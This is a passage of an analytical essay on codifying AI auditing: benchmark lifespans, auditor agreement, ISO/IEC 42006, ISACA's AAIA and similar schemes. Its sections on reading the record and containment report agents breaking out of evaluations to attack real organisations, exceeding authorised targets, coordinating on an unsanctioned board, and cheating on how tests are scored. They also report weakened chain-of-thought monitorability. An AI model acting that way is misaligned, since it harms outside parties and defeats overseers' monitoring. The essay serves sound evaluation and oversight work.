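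Adan and colleagues looked at what each institute did in three exercises. In one, a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and labelled test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the main testing and analysis, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. In all three, the institutes that led the work also ran the models.

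This is a sensible way to share work, but it gives little evidence of whether the ten institutes would agree if each did its own audit. Members who contribute different parts of a test cannot contradict each other the way rival teams can. Adan and colleagues were also studying who has authority over evaluations, not whether the results matched.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since agreed on its first guidance for evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). UK AISI expects such agreement to make evaluations easier to compare. It may well be right, though institutes that adopt the same method could also make the same mistake.

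Academic work on AI auditing has not settled on a common method. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents about audits of how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. About two thirds of the documents proposed an audit instead of applying an existing method, and these proposals took more than 28 forms, from scorecards to simulations. Together, the documents set out to assess 33 different qualities, averaging seven per document. If the qualities had been chosen independently for each document, two documents picked at random would share only two or three.

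The review is weak evidence about frontier models. Davis and colleagues searched the literature in November 2024, and only 29% of the documents covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. An auditor of a surgical robot also has good reason to assess different qualities than an auditor of a hiring tool. More troubling, many documents treated a model's accuracy as if it were the performance of the whole system, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

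### How much agreement a codified field achieves

Financial auditors have written standards, examinations and licences, but inspectors still find many faults in their work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audits of companies listed in the United States. In about 39% of the audits it reviewed in its 2024 inspections, it found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest American firms, the figure was about 20%, down from 26%.

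These percentages show that a profession can write down its methods and enforce them without getting most practitioners to follow them every time. They do not apply to all audits, because the PCAOB often picks riskier ones. They also do not mean that 39% of the opinions were wrong, since a company's accounts can be accurate even if its auditor checked too little.

The PCAOB can count deficient audits because its inspectors have a codified standard to compare them with, as the Comptroller's staff did in New York. Nobody could produce a similar count for audits of frontier models today.

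In an experiment Robert Ashton published in 1974, 63 auditors rated the controls in 32 invented payroll systems. The average correlation between two auditors' ratings was about 0.70, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the same auditors rated the systems again some weeks later, their new ratings correlated with their earlier ones at about 0.81 on average. The task was simple and the field mature, so it would be unreasonable to demand that AI auditors agree perfectly before anyone writes them a standard, though accountants at least know roughly how much they disagree.

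### An experiment that would settle more

To measure agreement between AI auditors, someone would have to give several teams the same system and the same claim, with the same access and number of days, and keep them from seeing each other's work until all had reported. Anthropic's auditing game came close, but the teams had unequal access and were looking for a hidden objective instead of forming an opinion on a claim.

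If the teams disagreed, the organisers would also need to know why, so they could vary how much the teams had in common.

| What the teams share | Where disagreement could come from |
|---|---|
| The claim only | Criteria, tests or judgment |
| The claim and the criteria | Tests or judgment |
| The claim, the criteria and one set of test records | Judgment |

If teams agreed once they had common criteria, the field would mostly need someone to write the criteria. But if they still gave opposite opinions from the same records of 300 attempts, an examiner could not fairly mark either opinion wrong unless one team had made a plain error.

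Social scientists have already run an experiment like the one in the last row. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues reported giving 29 teams the same data and asking them whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had made different reasonable choices about how to analyse the data, even though statistics has textbooks and examinations.

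Agreement alone would not show that the teams were accurate. If an attack takes a team ten days on average to find, two teams with half a day each would agree about 91% of the time, almost always because both had missed it. The organisers should therefore plant abilities in some of the models so that they can measure accuracy as well. The teams should also audit several models, because a team that approves everything would look reliable if the only model it audited was safe.

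The organisers would need to define agreement carefully. If six of eight teams approved a model and two rejected it, most people would call that broad agreement, even though two of those teams picked at random would agree only 57% of the time. The figure would be 50% if every team had tossed a coin.

If eight teams each audited six models, the 48 audits would cost between $14 million and $29 million at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate for AAL-1. The upper figure is less than 3% of the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in embedded evaluation. Finding eight qualified teams might be harder than paying them, especially if the teams must not have trained together or shared tools.

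Developers might also refuse to let eight groups of outsiders examine their newest model. The organisers could instead use models whose weights anyone can download, but they would then be testing whether auditors agree about models, not about companies. The company part of an audit is difficult to repeat under any conditions, because an engineer interviewed by eight teams about the same decision could rehearse her answer from one interview to the next.

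## How quickly AI evaluation methods go out of date

An experiment that gave eight teams the same six models would take months to organise, and some of the teams' tests might be obsolete before anyone published the results. Critics who think AI evaluation is too immature to codify argue more generally that whatever an examiner or a standards body writes down will soon be wrong. How soon depends on whether they record the names of tests, the methods behind them or the reasoning behind the methods.

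### How long benchmarks last

Benchmarks are the evaluation methods whose useful life is easiest to measure. The table shows the time from each benchmark's launch until models had nearly perfect scores or OpenAI stopped recommending it.

| Benchmark | Launch | End | Lifetime | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | OpenAI dropped it over flawed tasks and leaked answers |
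| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | July 2026 | At most 16 months | Best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to above 90% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months | Best score rose from about 5% to 97.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | July 2026 | Under 10 months | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | Under 6 months | Best score rose from 0.37% to 99.9% on one harness and 62.7% on another |

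The median AI evaluation method goes out of date in 14 months. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the most striking case because its makers designed it to last. Mathematicians spent weeks on each problem, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, once wrote that AI might not solve some of them for decades. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

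Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from about October 2025, reported a record of 13%, up from about 5% in July. At that pace, models would not have reached Astra's score until the middle of 2028, so anyone drafting a standard in late 2025 would reasonably have expected the test to last for years. But the record was already 38% in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, from about March 2026, and the test was obsolete six months later.

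The first and last scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 12 of the 50 problems were corrected in June 2026 and seven were removed. Astra's 97.6% equals 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Even if we count all 19 corrected or removed problems as failures, Astra would have solved 28 of the original 48 private problems, or 58%, so the corrections explain only part of the rise.

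These five tests are famous, and developers try hardest to do well on famous tests, so obscure ones may last longer. Still, one of SWE-bench's creators wrote on Hacker News in April 2026 that "all benchmarks and benchmark paradigms eventually become saturated", and he included SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was 93.9%. Two months later, Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* still listed the same test as unsaturated. Epoch labels it "Flawed" but continues to run it. To retire outdated tests promptly, a standards body would first have to decide who determines that a test is outdated.

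Saturation also matters less for some purposes than others. A test that every new model passes can't rank them, but it can still refute a claim that a model lacks the ability. However, an auditor loses the reassurance she used to get when a model failed, so she needs a harder test. Epoch already has one in mathematics, a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, of which Astra solved two.

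### When a syllabus names a test

If examiners in late 2025 had asked which benchmark best measures a model's programming ability, they might have marked SWE-bench Verified as correct. By the end of February 2026, OpenAI was telling developers to stop reporting it and recommending SWE-Bench Pro instead. The examiners could have changed their answer to match, but OpenAI retracted that recommendation after four and a half months, so a candidate who failed in June for doubting SWE-Bench Pro would have had good grounds to complain in July.

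Slow revision makes this worse. If examiners update a syllabus every three years, as the American engineering examiners typically did, and add a new test that lasts the median 14 months, that test will be out of date for 22 of the 36 months between updates.

Examiners could avoid the problem by asking about a faulty test without requiring candidates to choose a preferred test. They might describe a benchmark in which 30% of the tasks are broken and ask what a score of 80% shows. That question would be fair in both 2024 and 2034. But it tests only whether a candidate can reason about benchmarks, and an employer may also want to know whether she has heard that this year's popular benchmark is broken.

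### From question sets to long tasks

Methods have changed more slowly than tests. In February 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), now the AI Security Institute, listed four techniques: sets of questions, red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps people with harmful tasks, and tests of agents that plan and use tools. Evaluators still use all four but rely on them differently.

In one of the institute's early results, models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Agents were much weaker. When METR told one to steal a student volunteer's login details, it researched him and drafted a convincing email but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. By 2026 METR was using tasks that take skilled people many hours, and the institute was asking models to attack whole simulated networks.

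The ARC-AGI tests changed in a similar way. In the first two versions, models inferred a pattern from fixed examples. In the third, they play a game without instructions. A model's score for each level is the square of the ratio of a person's moves to its own. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a model that needs 100 moves where a person needs 10 gets 1%, not 10%.

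The harness affects scores more on long tasks, because a model has to remember what it has already tried. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it ranked models without custom harnesses and with an identical prompt. In July, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this setup had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting let the model keep its reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old material that would otherwise have been cut off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 7.8% without the settings and 38.3% with them.

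François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, replied that general-purpose settings were fair if every customer could use them, but that harnesses built for the benchmark were not. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from two harnesses side by side. The accepted way of running its games had changed within six months, although the games had stayed the same.

### Reading the record

Long tasks also leave long records, which evaluators have learned to read because a score doesn't show how a model reached its answer, and a correct answer may not reflect the ability it seems to. When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, models had solved only three problems, and those solutions relied on correct but poorly justified assumptions. The mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close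 to his own.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows how far people can turn such reading into a procedure. An automatic filter flagged tasks partly by reading the models' attempts, and engineers judged each flagged task before seeing the software's analysis, so that it would not sway them. Their judgments overlapped with the software's in 74% of cases for the kinds of fault it had identified. OpenAI added that better models have recently made these flaws easier to find. Some turnover in methods is therefore improvement, and a standard that fixed the 2024 practice of having three people read each task would have excluded a better method.

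Reading what a model writes may become less useful for another reason. Evaluators have relied on a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, to look for deception and for remarks about being tested. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that its new model, Astra, "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

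OpenAI qualified this finding. Its evidence came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It had found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and it judged Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. The finding therefore doesn't show that Astra conceals its intentions in normal use, but an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning learns less than she would from the same result on an earlier model.

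Developers can unintentionally shorten the useful life of chain-of-thought monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use in Astra of looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its work internally. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". An auditor could still read the commands a model ran and the messages it sent, because those have to reach the outside world in some form. A rule requiring auditors to inspect a model's actions would therefore probably stay useful longer than one requiring them to inspect its reasoning.

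### Keeping the model inside the test

Evaluators used to isolate a model mainly to stop it cheating. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation runs the benchmark without network access for this reason and deletes each project's later history, which contains the human solution.

Incidents that came to light in July 2026 showed that isolating agents during evaluations also protects outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations,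 some as early as April.

OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers get, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute later got the opposite ranking from a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. A pre-release Astra carried out an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor can't rely on either result to predict what a model will do in her own test.

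She should therefore plan for the model to try to escape the test environment. If the simulated networks in the earlier example had been connected to the internet, any of her 300 attempts could have become a real attack by a model whose refusals she had removed. Before she starts, she needs to confirm that the test machines can't reach outside systems, remove any real passwords, and keep separate agents from sharing storage. Someone also has to watch the logs during the run and be able to stop it. Security testers already know much of this, but an expert in bias audits or laboratory biology might not.

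Containment is a new part of the evaluator's job, but it is unusually easy to enforce because a disciplinary board could check her records to see whether she had looked for an open connection. When she tests a model on the developer's computers, the board would also have to establish who was responsible for the connection.

### Sorting one guide from 2024

If the basic knowledge is durable, a guide from a few years ago should still be mostly sound. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, contains about 22 separate pieces of practical advice, excluding open questions and options the institute was only considering. Two years later, 15 still hold, five need amending and two are obsolete.

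The 15 that hold are these:

- **Planning.** Start from a specific path to harm. Decide beforehand which results would cross a threshold. Test each domain, because weakness in one doesn't imply weakness in another. Imitate the kind of user who causes concern. Have experts check that stand-in tasks represent the real danger.
- **Testing.** Keep the tasks used for elicitation apart from those used for scoring. Compare results with people or other models. Calibrate automatic graders against experts. Break hard tasks into milestones. Draw no strong conclusions from automated tests alone.
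- **Dealing with the developer and reporting.** Write the method and outline the report before access begins. Obtain a version of the model without refusals. Talk to the developer's engineers. Test again after major changes. Do not present the result as a certificate of safety.

The other seven have aged for different reasons.

| Advice in 2024 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use training computing power to help choose which models to test | Amend | Tools and settings added later can change a model's abilities greatly |
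| Score agents automatically by whether they find a hidden "flag" | Amend | A model may get the flag by cheating, so someone must read the record |
| Elicit abilities through prompts, settings, further training, broken safeguards and scaffolding | Amend | The list needs ways of preserving a model's memory during long tasks |
| Protect confidential information | Amend | The evaluator must also contain the model |
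| Seek guarantees that the developer will not log the tests | Amend | Someone must be able to watch a run and stop it |
| Start deeper tests when quick ones show an advance on earlier models | Obsolete | A saturated test cannot show an advance |
| Allow a few days for quick tests, one to two weeks for standard ones and several weeks for the deepest | Obsolete | The deepest include trials with people, and the laboratory trial of beginners took more than a year |

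Most of the advice that held up is general, and most of what aged is tied to a particular technique, proxy or schedule. This pattern would probably remain even if someone else divided the advice differently or thought the timetable only needed amending. The obsolete trigger for deeper testing is the most dangerous item because it would fail without anyone noticing. If the last model and the new one both score 98% on the quick test, the rule would not trigger deeper testing, however much more capable the new model is.

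After two years, 15 of the 22 items were still intact. At that rate, half would need changing after a little under four years. The rate will probably fall, because the items quickest to go out of date have already done so.

The count is too favourable in one respect, because it can't include advice the institute never gave. The guide's security section covers code names, need-to-know access and protection against intruders, but not how to contain the model under test. It mentions that someone might deliberately make a model fail a test, but has no procedure for a model that recognises a test or cheats on it. A candidate who had learned all 22 items in 2024 would have known mostly sound advice but still been unprepared for July 2026.

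### Decades, years and months

The most durable parts of an auditor's knowledge are decades old, mostly not about AI, and don't depend on what models can do. The Wilson formula for small samples dates from 1927. Independence, suitable criteria and the duty to weigh contrary evidence come from accounting, and the argument that a test is valid only for a particular use comes from psychology.

A second layer seems to last for years. It includes the four techniques from 2024, the need for strong elicitation, the separation of practice tasks from test tasks, and now containment. There is less evidence for how long this layer lasts, since the older of the institute's two documents is less than three years old, and nobody can yet say whether its techniques will still be in use after ten years.

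Named benchmarks, harness settings and rules for scoring a model that cheats last only months. The same may be true of how far an auditor can trust a model's written reasoning, since a single release can change it.

Findings about a particular system can go out of date even sooner. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as developers change models and the software around them. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. They would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, re-examine a company after a major release or incident, and use software to monitor the parts that change constantly.

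An auditor can't work from the oldest layer of knowledge alone. Suppose she had tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in early July 2026 and recorded 7.8%. Even if she had been independent, fixed her criteria in advance and correctly calculated the interval around the score, she would have badly underestimated the model unless she knew that her harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move.

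## What existing AI audit standards and examinations cover

An auditor who trusted the 7.8% figure could probably still have passed most current AI audit examinations. Several organisations sell credentials to AI auditors or publish standards for the firms that employ them. Knowing how examiners normally decide what to test helps in judging whether these organisations have codified the field.

### How examiners build an examination

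Examiners for established occupations usually begin with a survey. They list the tasks practitioners might do, and ask a large sample of them how often they do each one and how much harm a mistake would cause. A common way to turn the answers into a weighted syllabus is to multiply the two ratings. With invented ratings for three tasks, a 90-question examination might look like this:

| Task | Frequency (1–5) | Harm from a mistake (1–5) | Product | Questions |
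|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a company's AI policies | 5 | 3 | 15 | 42 |
| Testing a hiring tool for bias | 3 | 4 | 12 | 34 |
| Judging whether a model lacks a dangerous ability | 1 | 5 | 5 | 14 |

The weights only make sense if the respondents do roughly the same job. If half of them spend 80% of their time on policies and 20% on testing, and the other half do the opposite, the average is an even split that matches neither group's work. Examiners also have to assume that common practice is good practice. A syllabus based on a survey of American surgeons in 1930 would have emphasized the radical mastectomy, which later trials found did not improve survival over less extensive surgery.

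Practitioners then write the questions. ISACA, an association of information-technology auditors, states in its *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Exam Candidate Guide* that each question has four options and one best answer. The exam also includes "pre-test" questions that do not count towards the score. Examiners normally use these to find out whether a new question works. If 40 of the 50 highest-scoring candidates but only 20 of the 50 lowest-scoring answer a question correctly, it separates strong candidates from weak ones and the examiners keep it. If the question is how many days of elicitation an auditor needs, strong candidates disagree, so perhaps 18 of the top 50 and 17 of the bottom 50 choose the official answer. The examiners then drop the question because it looks defective.

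A panel sets the pass mark, often by the Angoff method. Each panellist estimates the chance that a barely competent practitioner would answer each question correctly, and the pass mark is the sum of these estimates, averaged across the panel. If the estimates average 0.62 over 90 questions, the mark is 56. But one panellist's estimates might average 0.50 and another's 0.74, which imply pass marks of 45 and 67, so a mark of 56 would match neither panellist's idea of competence.

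Finally, examiners repeat the survey every few years. ISACA revised the content of CISA, its main audit examination, in 2019 and 2024. A five-year cycle suits an occupation whose tasks change slowly, but it is more than four times the median life of the benchmarks discussed in the previous section.

This procedure protects candidates from unfair questions, but it also gives rare tasks low weights and removes disputed questions at the trial stage. In an unsettled field, examiners who follow it properly will therefore tend to produce an examination with few errors and very little about the methods practitioners disagree on.

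### ISO's rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. A company can pay a certification body to check that it meets the standard. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets out what those bodies must do, in addition to the general rules for certifying any management system.

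BSI had certified companies to ISO/IEC 42001, including KPMG Australia, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. BSI (2025) said the new standard would protect against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says it specifies the competence auditors need because "this is a new certification market". Critics of codification consider the field too new for written rules, while BSI gives its newness as a reason to write more. BSI sells both the standard and the certificates, so it has an interest in this view.

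Much of 42006 concerns conduct. The main rules are these:

- A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.
- It may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name.
- It may not outsource the certification work.
- It must have insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.
- It must ask each client beforehand whether there is any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, that the auditors may not see.

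Under ISO's rule, if the certifier concludes that it can't audit the system adequately without the missing information, the audit can't take place until the client arranges access. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are weaker because OpenAI may withhold information and the assessment still goes ahead. ISO could write the stricter rule because the rule doesn't depend on anyone's view of how to test a model.

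ISO also sets conditions for individual auditors. They need an education equivalent to a university degree and four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, plus at least a year related to AI systems. They must also complete 24 hours of training and have done at least ten days of supervised auditing, or three management-system audits, within the last five years. An audit team must collectively know about risk management, data quality, bias, software development and machine learning. It must also be able to trace signs that people have been seriously harmed back to the part of the management system that failed.

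An auditor could meet all of these conditions without ever having tested a model, since she might have spent her year with AI systems writing policies for them. The competence requirements do not mention elicitation, red-teaming or the design of evaluations.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires lead auditors to have trained under someone who has conducted at least three audits to ISO/IEC 42001, but few people had done so when it came out in July 2025. For up to two years after 2025, it therefore allows three information-security audits to count instead. This is a sensible way to start a profession, but the first lead auditors may be learning about AI as they go.

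ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on how long an audit should take, with worked examples. Certifiers of management systems generally start their estimate of audit time from the number of people who work within the system. AEF-1 specifies 20 business days for evaluations, but the time an evaluator needs to discover a hidden ability depends little on the size of the developer's staff, and nobody has a formula for it.

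### What a certificate says about a model

If the developer in the earlier example shows the hospital a 42001 certificate, the hospital can conclude that an outsider examined how the company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and responds when something goes wrong. If the company's procedures require it to test each model before release, the certifier may have looked at records of those tests, but it would not have repeated them.

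A developer could receive the same certificate whether its model broke into simulated networks in none of 300 attempts or in 150, provided it recorded the result, assessed the risk and followed its procedure. A developer with a harmless model and careless records might fail the audit.

A certificate also has a scope, which might cover a customer-service product but not the research laboratory. Each company lists the controls it has chosen to apply in a "statement of applicability", and ISO requires the certificate to name the version of that statement. A careful buyer would ask for a copy of the statement. ISO also requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services, so a developer may advertise a certified management system but not a certified model.

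National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In September 2025 UKAS reported that seven certifiers, including BSI and Schellman, were close to accreditation for 42001, and that 12 more were applying. It acknowledged that AI was changing so fast that it was hard to build a credible framework, and had appointed a technical committee to define what good certification is.

ISO reviews each international standard at least every five years, so 42001 is due for review by the end of 2028 and 42006 by mid-2030. A revision often takes about three more years. 42006 cites the 2023 edition of 42001, and only that edition applies until the reference is amended. The slow cycle matters less because 42006 names no benchmarks, which would go out of date between revisions.

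### ISACA's examination

ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) is a certification for individuals. Candidates have 150 minutes to answer 90 multiple-choice questions across three domains. They need a scaled score of 450 on a range from 200 to 800, which does not correspond to a fixed percentage of correct answers.

| Domain | Weight | Questions out of 90 | Topics include |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance and risk | 33% | About 30 | Policies, risk management, privacy, regulation |
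| AI operations | 46% | About 41 | Data, development, change management, testing, threats, incidents |
| AI auditing tools and techniques | 21% | About 19 | Planning, sampling, evidence, data analytics, reports |

The topic closest to evaluating a model in ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* is "testing techniques for AI solutions", one of seven in the second domain. If the seven have equal weight, it accounts for about six questions, which would have to cover everything from fraud detection to chatbots. Candidates pass on their total score, so one who got all six wrong could almost certainly still pass. ISACA bans calculators and notes, so candidates can't reasonably be expected to calculate the chance that a model with a 1% success rate fails 300 times in a row.

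The outline lists 23 tasks that the examination supports, and 21 of them begin with "evaluate". In most cases, the auditor evaluates a policy, programme or control. One task is to evaluate "algorithms and models", but the purpose is to check that they fit the company's business objectives, policies and procedures. Two other tasks are about using AI to carry out audits.

ISACA's AAIA certificate is open only to people who already hold an audit or accounting qualification. ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* lists as eligible anyone with a CISA, and certified internal auditors and accountants from several countries if they work in IT audit or advisory roles. ISACA's *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* describes the certificate as one for professionals who already understand the auditing process. It adds some knowledge of AI to their training but doesn't teach AI specialists how to audit.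 A METR researcher who has tested models for years would first need one of these qualifications to become certified.

To keep the certificate, holders must complete ten hours of AI-related education a year and 30 over three years, according to ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?* They must also keep their original qualification, pay an annual fee and follow ISACA's code of ethics. They do not have to retake the examination, according to *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*, an entry in the American careers database O*NET OnLine. ISACA (2026) appears to require that all 30 hours match the examination outline from 2027, so an out-of-date outline would also limit what holders learn after certification. The current outline dates from June 2025, and the candidate guide gives no date for the next one. People who pass have five years to apply for the certificate, so someone who sat the examination in 2025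 could first use the title as late as 2030.

ISACA can investigate AAIA holders who break its code and revoke their certification. But an auditor who lost the certification could still audit AI, because the law does not require it.

ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people, requires those bodies to analyse the job and keep the analysis current. ISACA's guide lists four of its certificates as accredited under this standard, but not the AAIA, which was new in 2025. The guide gives the AAIA's domain weights but no basis for them. ISACA has surveyed practitioners for its older examinations and may well have done the same for the AAIA.

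### Four smaller schemes

IAPP's AI Governance Professional (AIGP) examination is for people who manage AI inside an organisation. IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025) gives each domain a minimum and maximum number of questions instead of a fixed weight, so examiners have some room to adjust. IAPP said at launch that it would review the syllabus every six months because the world was changing so quickly. That is much more often than ISO reviews its standards, although a review need not lead to a change.

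The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) began in late 2023, planning to offer training, then set certification standards, and eventually investigate members who ignored those standards. Gemma Galdon-Clavell, one of its founders, told IAPP that some of her clients had bought software to find and reduce bias, and that her firm had to tell them the software did not do this. An auditor needs to understand evaluation to notice such a failure. Civic Tech Field Guide's *International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA)* includes the association's description of itself as the only global professional body in the field, with "rigorous standards and methodologies". Yet the group behind its Audit Body of Knowledge met at the Seville workshops, whose declaration conceded that the field had no agreed methods. According to A-LIGN, the signatories intend to align audits with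 ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006, which would supply rules for certifiers but not the missing methods.

ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria, covers the widest range of institutional topics. Its *IAAIS Audit Manual v1.5* (2023) has chapters on certification rules, documentation, appeals, the audit of top management, and the accreditation and licensing of auditors. It also has a curriculum on automation bias, deceptive design and disability inclusion, which most technical evaluators would not think to study.

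BABL AI's certificate comes nearest to testing whether a candidate understands evaluations. BABL AI's *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) describes five courses of about a week each, a practical project and an examination of about 40 questions based on case studies. In the sample case, a program ranks job applicants by how closely their résumés match the job description. Candidates must:

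- explain how the program could discriminate against a particular group
- describe a test for that discrimination, with the data it needs and a numerical measure
- calculate the ratio between selection rates of 30% and 40%, which is the 0.75 of New York's law
- identify the assumption behind those rates, which is that everyone ranked above some cut-off is selected

The second task asks the candidate to design an evaluation, and the last asks her to find a weakness in one. Both are good questions, and an examiner could defend the marking. But they concern a narrow tool and a measure that is decades old, and most of the examination is non-technical. BABL AI says that people who complete the training still need supervision by a more experienced auditor. Its statistics course aims to help non-technical auditors talk to specialists.

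| Scheme | Who wrote it | What it tests or regulates | Does it require candidates to design, run or judge a model evaluation? | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Joint AI committee of ISO and IEC | Certifiers of AI management systems | No; auditors judge the company's process | Review at least every five years |
| AAIA | ISACA | Qualified auditors' knowledge of AI governance, operations and audit technique | Judge, in perhaps six questions | No stated interval; outline from June 2025 |
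| AIGP | IAPP | Knowledge of AI governance | Not its focus | Review every six months promised |
| Audit Body of Knowledge | IAAA working group | Knowledge for a planned profession | Unclear from A-LIGN's account | No stated interval |
| Audit manual | ForHumanity | Conduct of audits and certification | Judge evidence against set criteria | No stated interval; version 1.5 in 2023 |
| AI & Algorithm Auditor | BABL AI | Risk, governance, statistics and assurance | Design and judge simple tests on paper | Holders renew every year |

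### Whether certified auditors do better audits

ISACA's *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* claims that the AAIA "validates expertise in conducting AI-focused audits", but does not compare holders' audits with anyone else's. ISACA's candidate guide lists higher pay, better chances of being hired and more credibility as benefits of its certificates, but holders could gain all three even if they were no better at auditing.

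Other professions have looked for evidence that examination scores predict results in practice. In 2014 John Norcini and colleagues compared doctors' scores on an American licensing examination with death rates among their patients in Pennsylvania hospitals who had heart attacks or heart failure. A score about 20 points higher was associated with a death rate about 4% lower in relative terms, though the researchers needed about 61,000 admissions to show this.

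AI auditors have no comparable record of outcomes, but testing them on models with planted abilities would take much less work. If uncertified auditors judged 60% of these models correctly and certified auditors 70%, researchers would need about 360 judgments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Eighteen people per group could supply them by judging 20 models each, which would take each person about a day. The researchers should test people before and after they study for the certificate, because those who choose to take it may already be better auditors.

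### The contested part

None of these six schemes, as their issuers describe them, requires a candidate to evaluate a general-purpose model, or to decide whether 300 failures and two days of elicitation are enough to support a developer's claim. Because the schemes mostly leave out test methods, they are not evidence against the objection that those methods are too immature to codify. They do show that some parts of AI auditing are ready. ISO has written rules on independence, access and experience, and accreditation bodies can refuse to accredit certifiers who ignore them. The ISO scheme has the firmest enforcement of the six but contains the least about models.

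Some of the six schemes are connected, so they don't count as six independent signs of agreement. Shea Brown runs BABL AI and is a central member of the IAAA. BABL AI uses ForHumanity's code of ethics until the IAAA's is ready, and it teaches ISO/IEC 42001 and ISAE 3000.

The issuers' best defence is that their exams cover the work most AI auditors do. The people DSIT counts in British AI assurance review hiring tools, fraud detectors and chatbots, and few will ever have to determine whether a frontier model can attack a network. A syllabus based on their work would therefore give frontier models a small share. Ordinary controls also matter at frontier developers. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and ISACA's tasks include evaluating a company's configuration management, access controls and incident handling. An auditor who checked these carefully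 might have found the open connection without knowing anything about elicitation.

The issuers could add that no single person needs every skill, since ISO lets an audit team divide the required competences among its members. An auditor with an AAIA could hire an engineer to test the model, but would still have to judge the engineer's work.

This answer is persuasive for a bank or an employer, but much less helpful to the hospital, which wants to know what the model can do and may see "Advanced in AI Audit" after the auditor's name. ISO requires a disclaimer on each certificate, and BABL AI puts one in its handbook. ISACA could add a similar disclaimer to the AAIA that the examination does not test whether the holder can evaluate a model.

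## Whether standards can be revised fast enough

A disclaimer would warn the hospital that ISACA's examination leaves out model testing, but an examination that covered it would soon need rewriting. The five benchmarks in the earlier table lasted a median of 14 months, while ISO may wait five years to review a standard and ISACA has given no date for its next outline. Doctors have had a slower version of this problem for decades, and some now use living guidelines, in which a panel revises individual recommendations as evidence arrives, without waiting for a new edition.

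### How medicine keeps a guideline current

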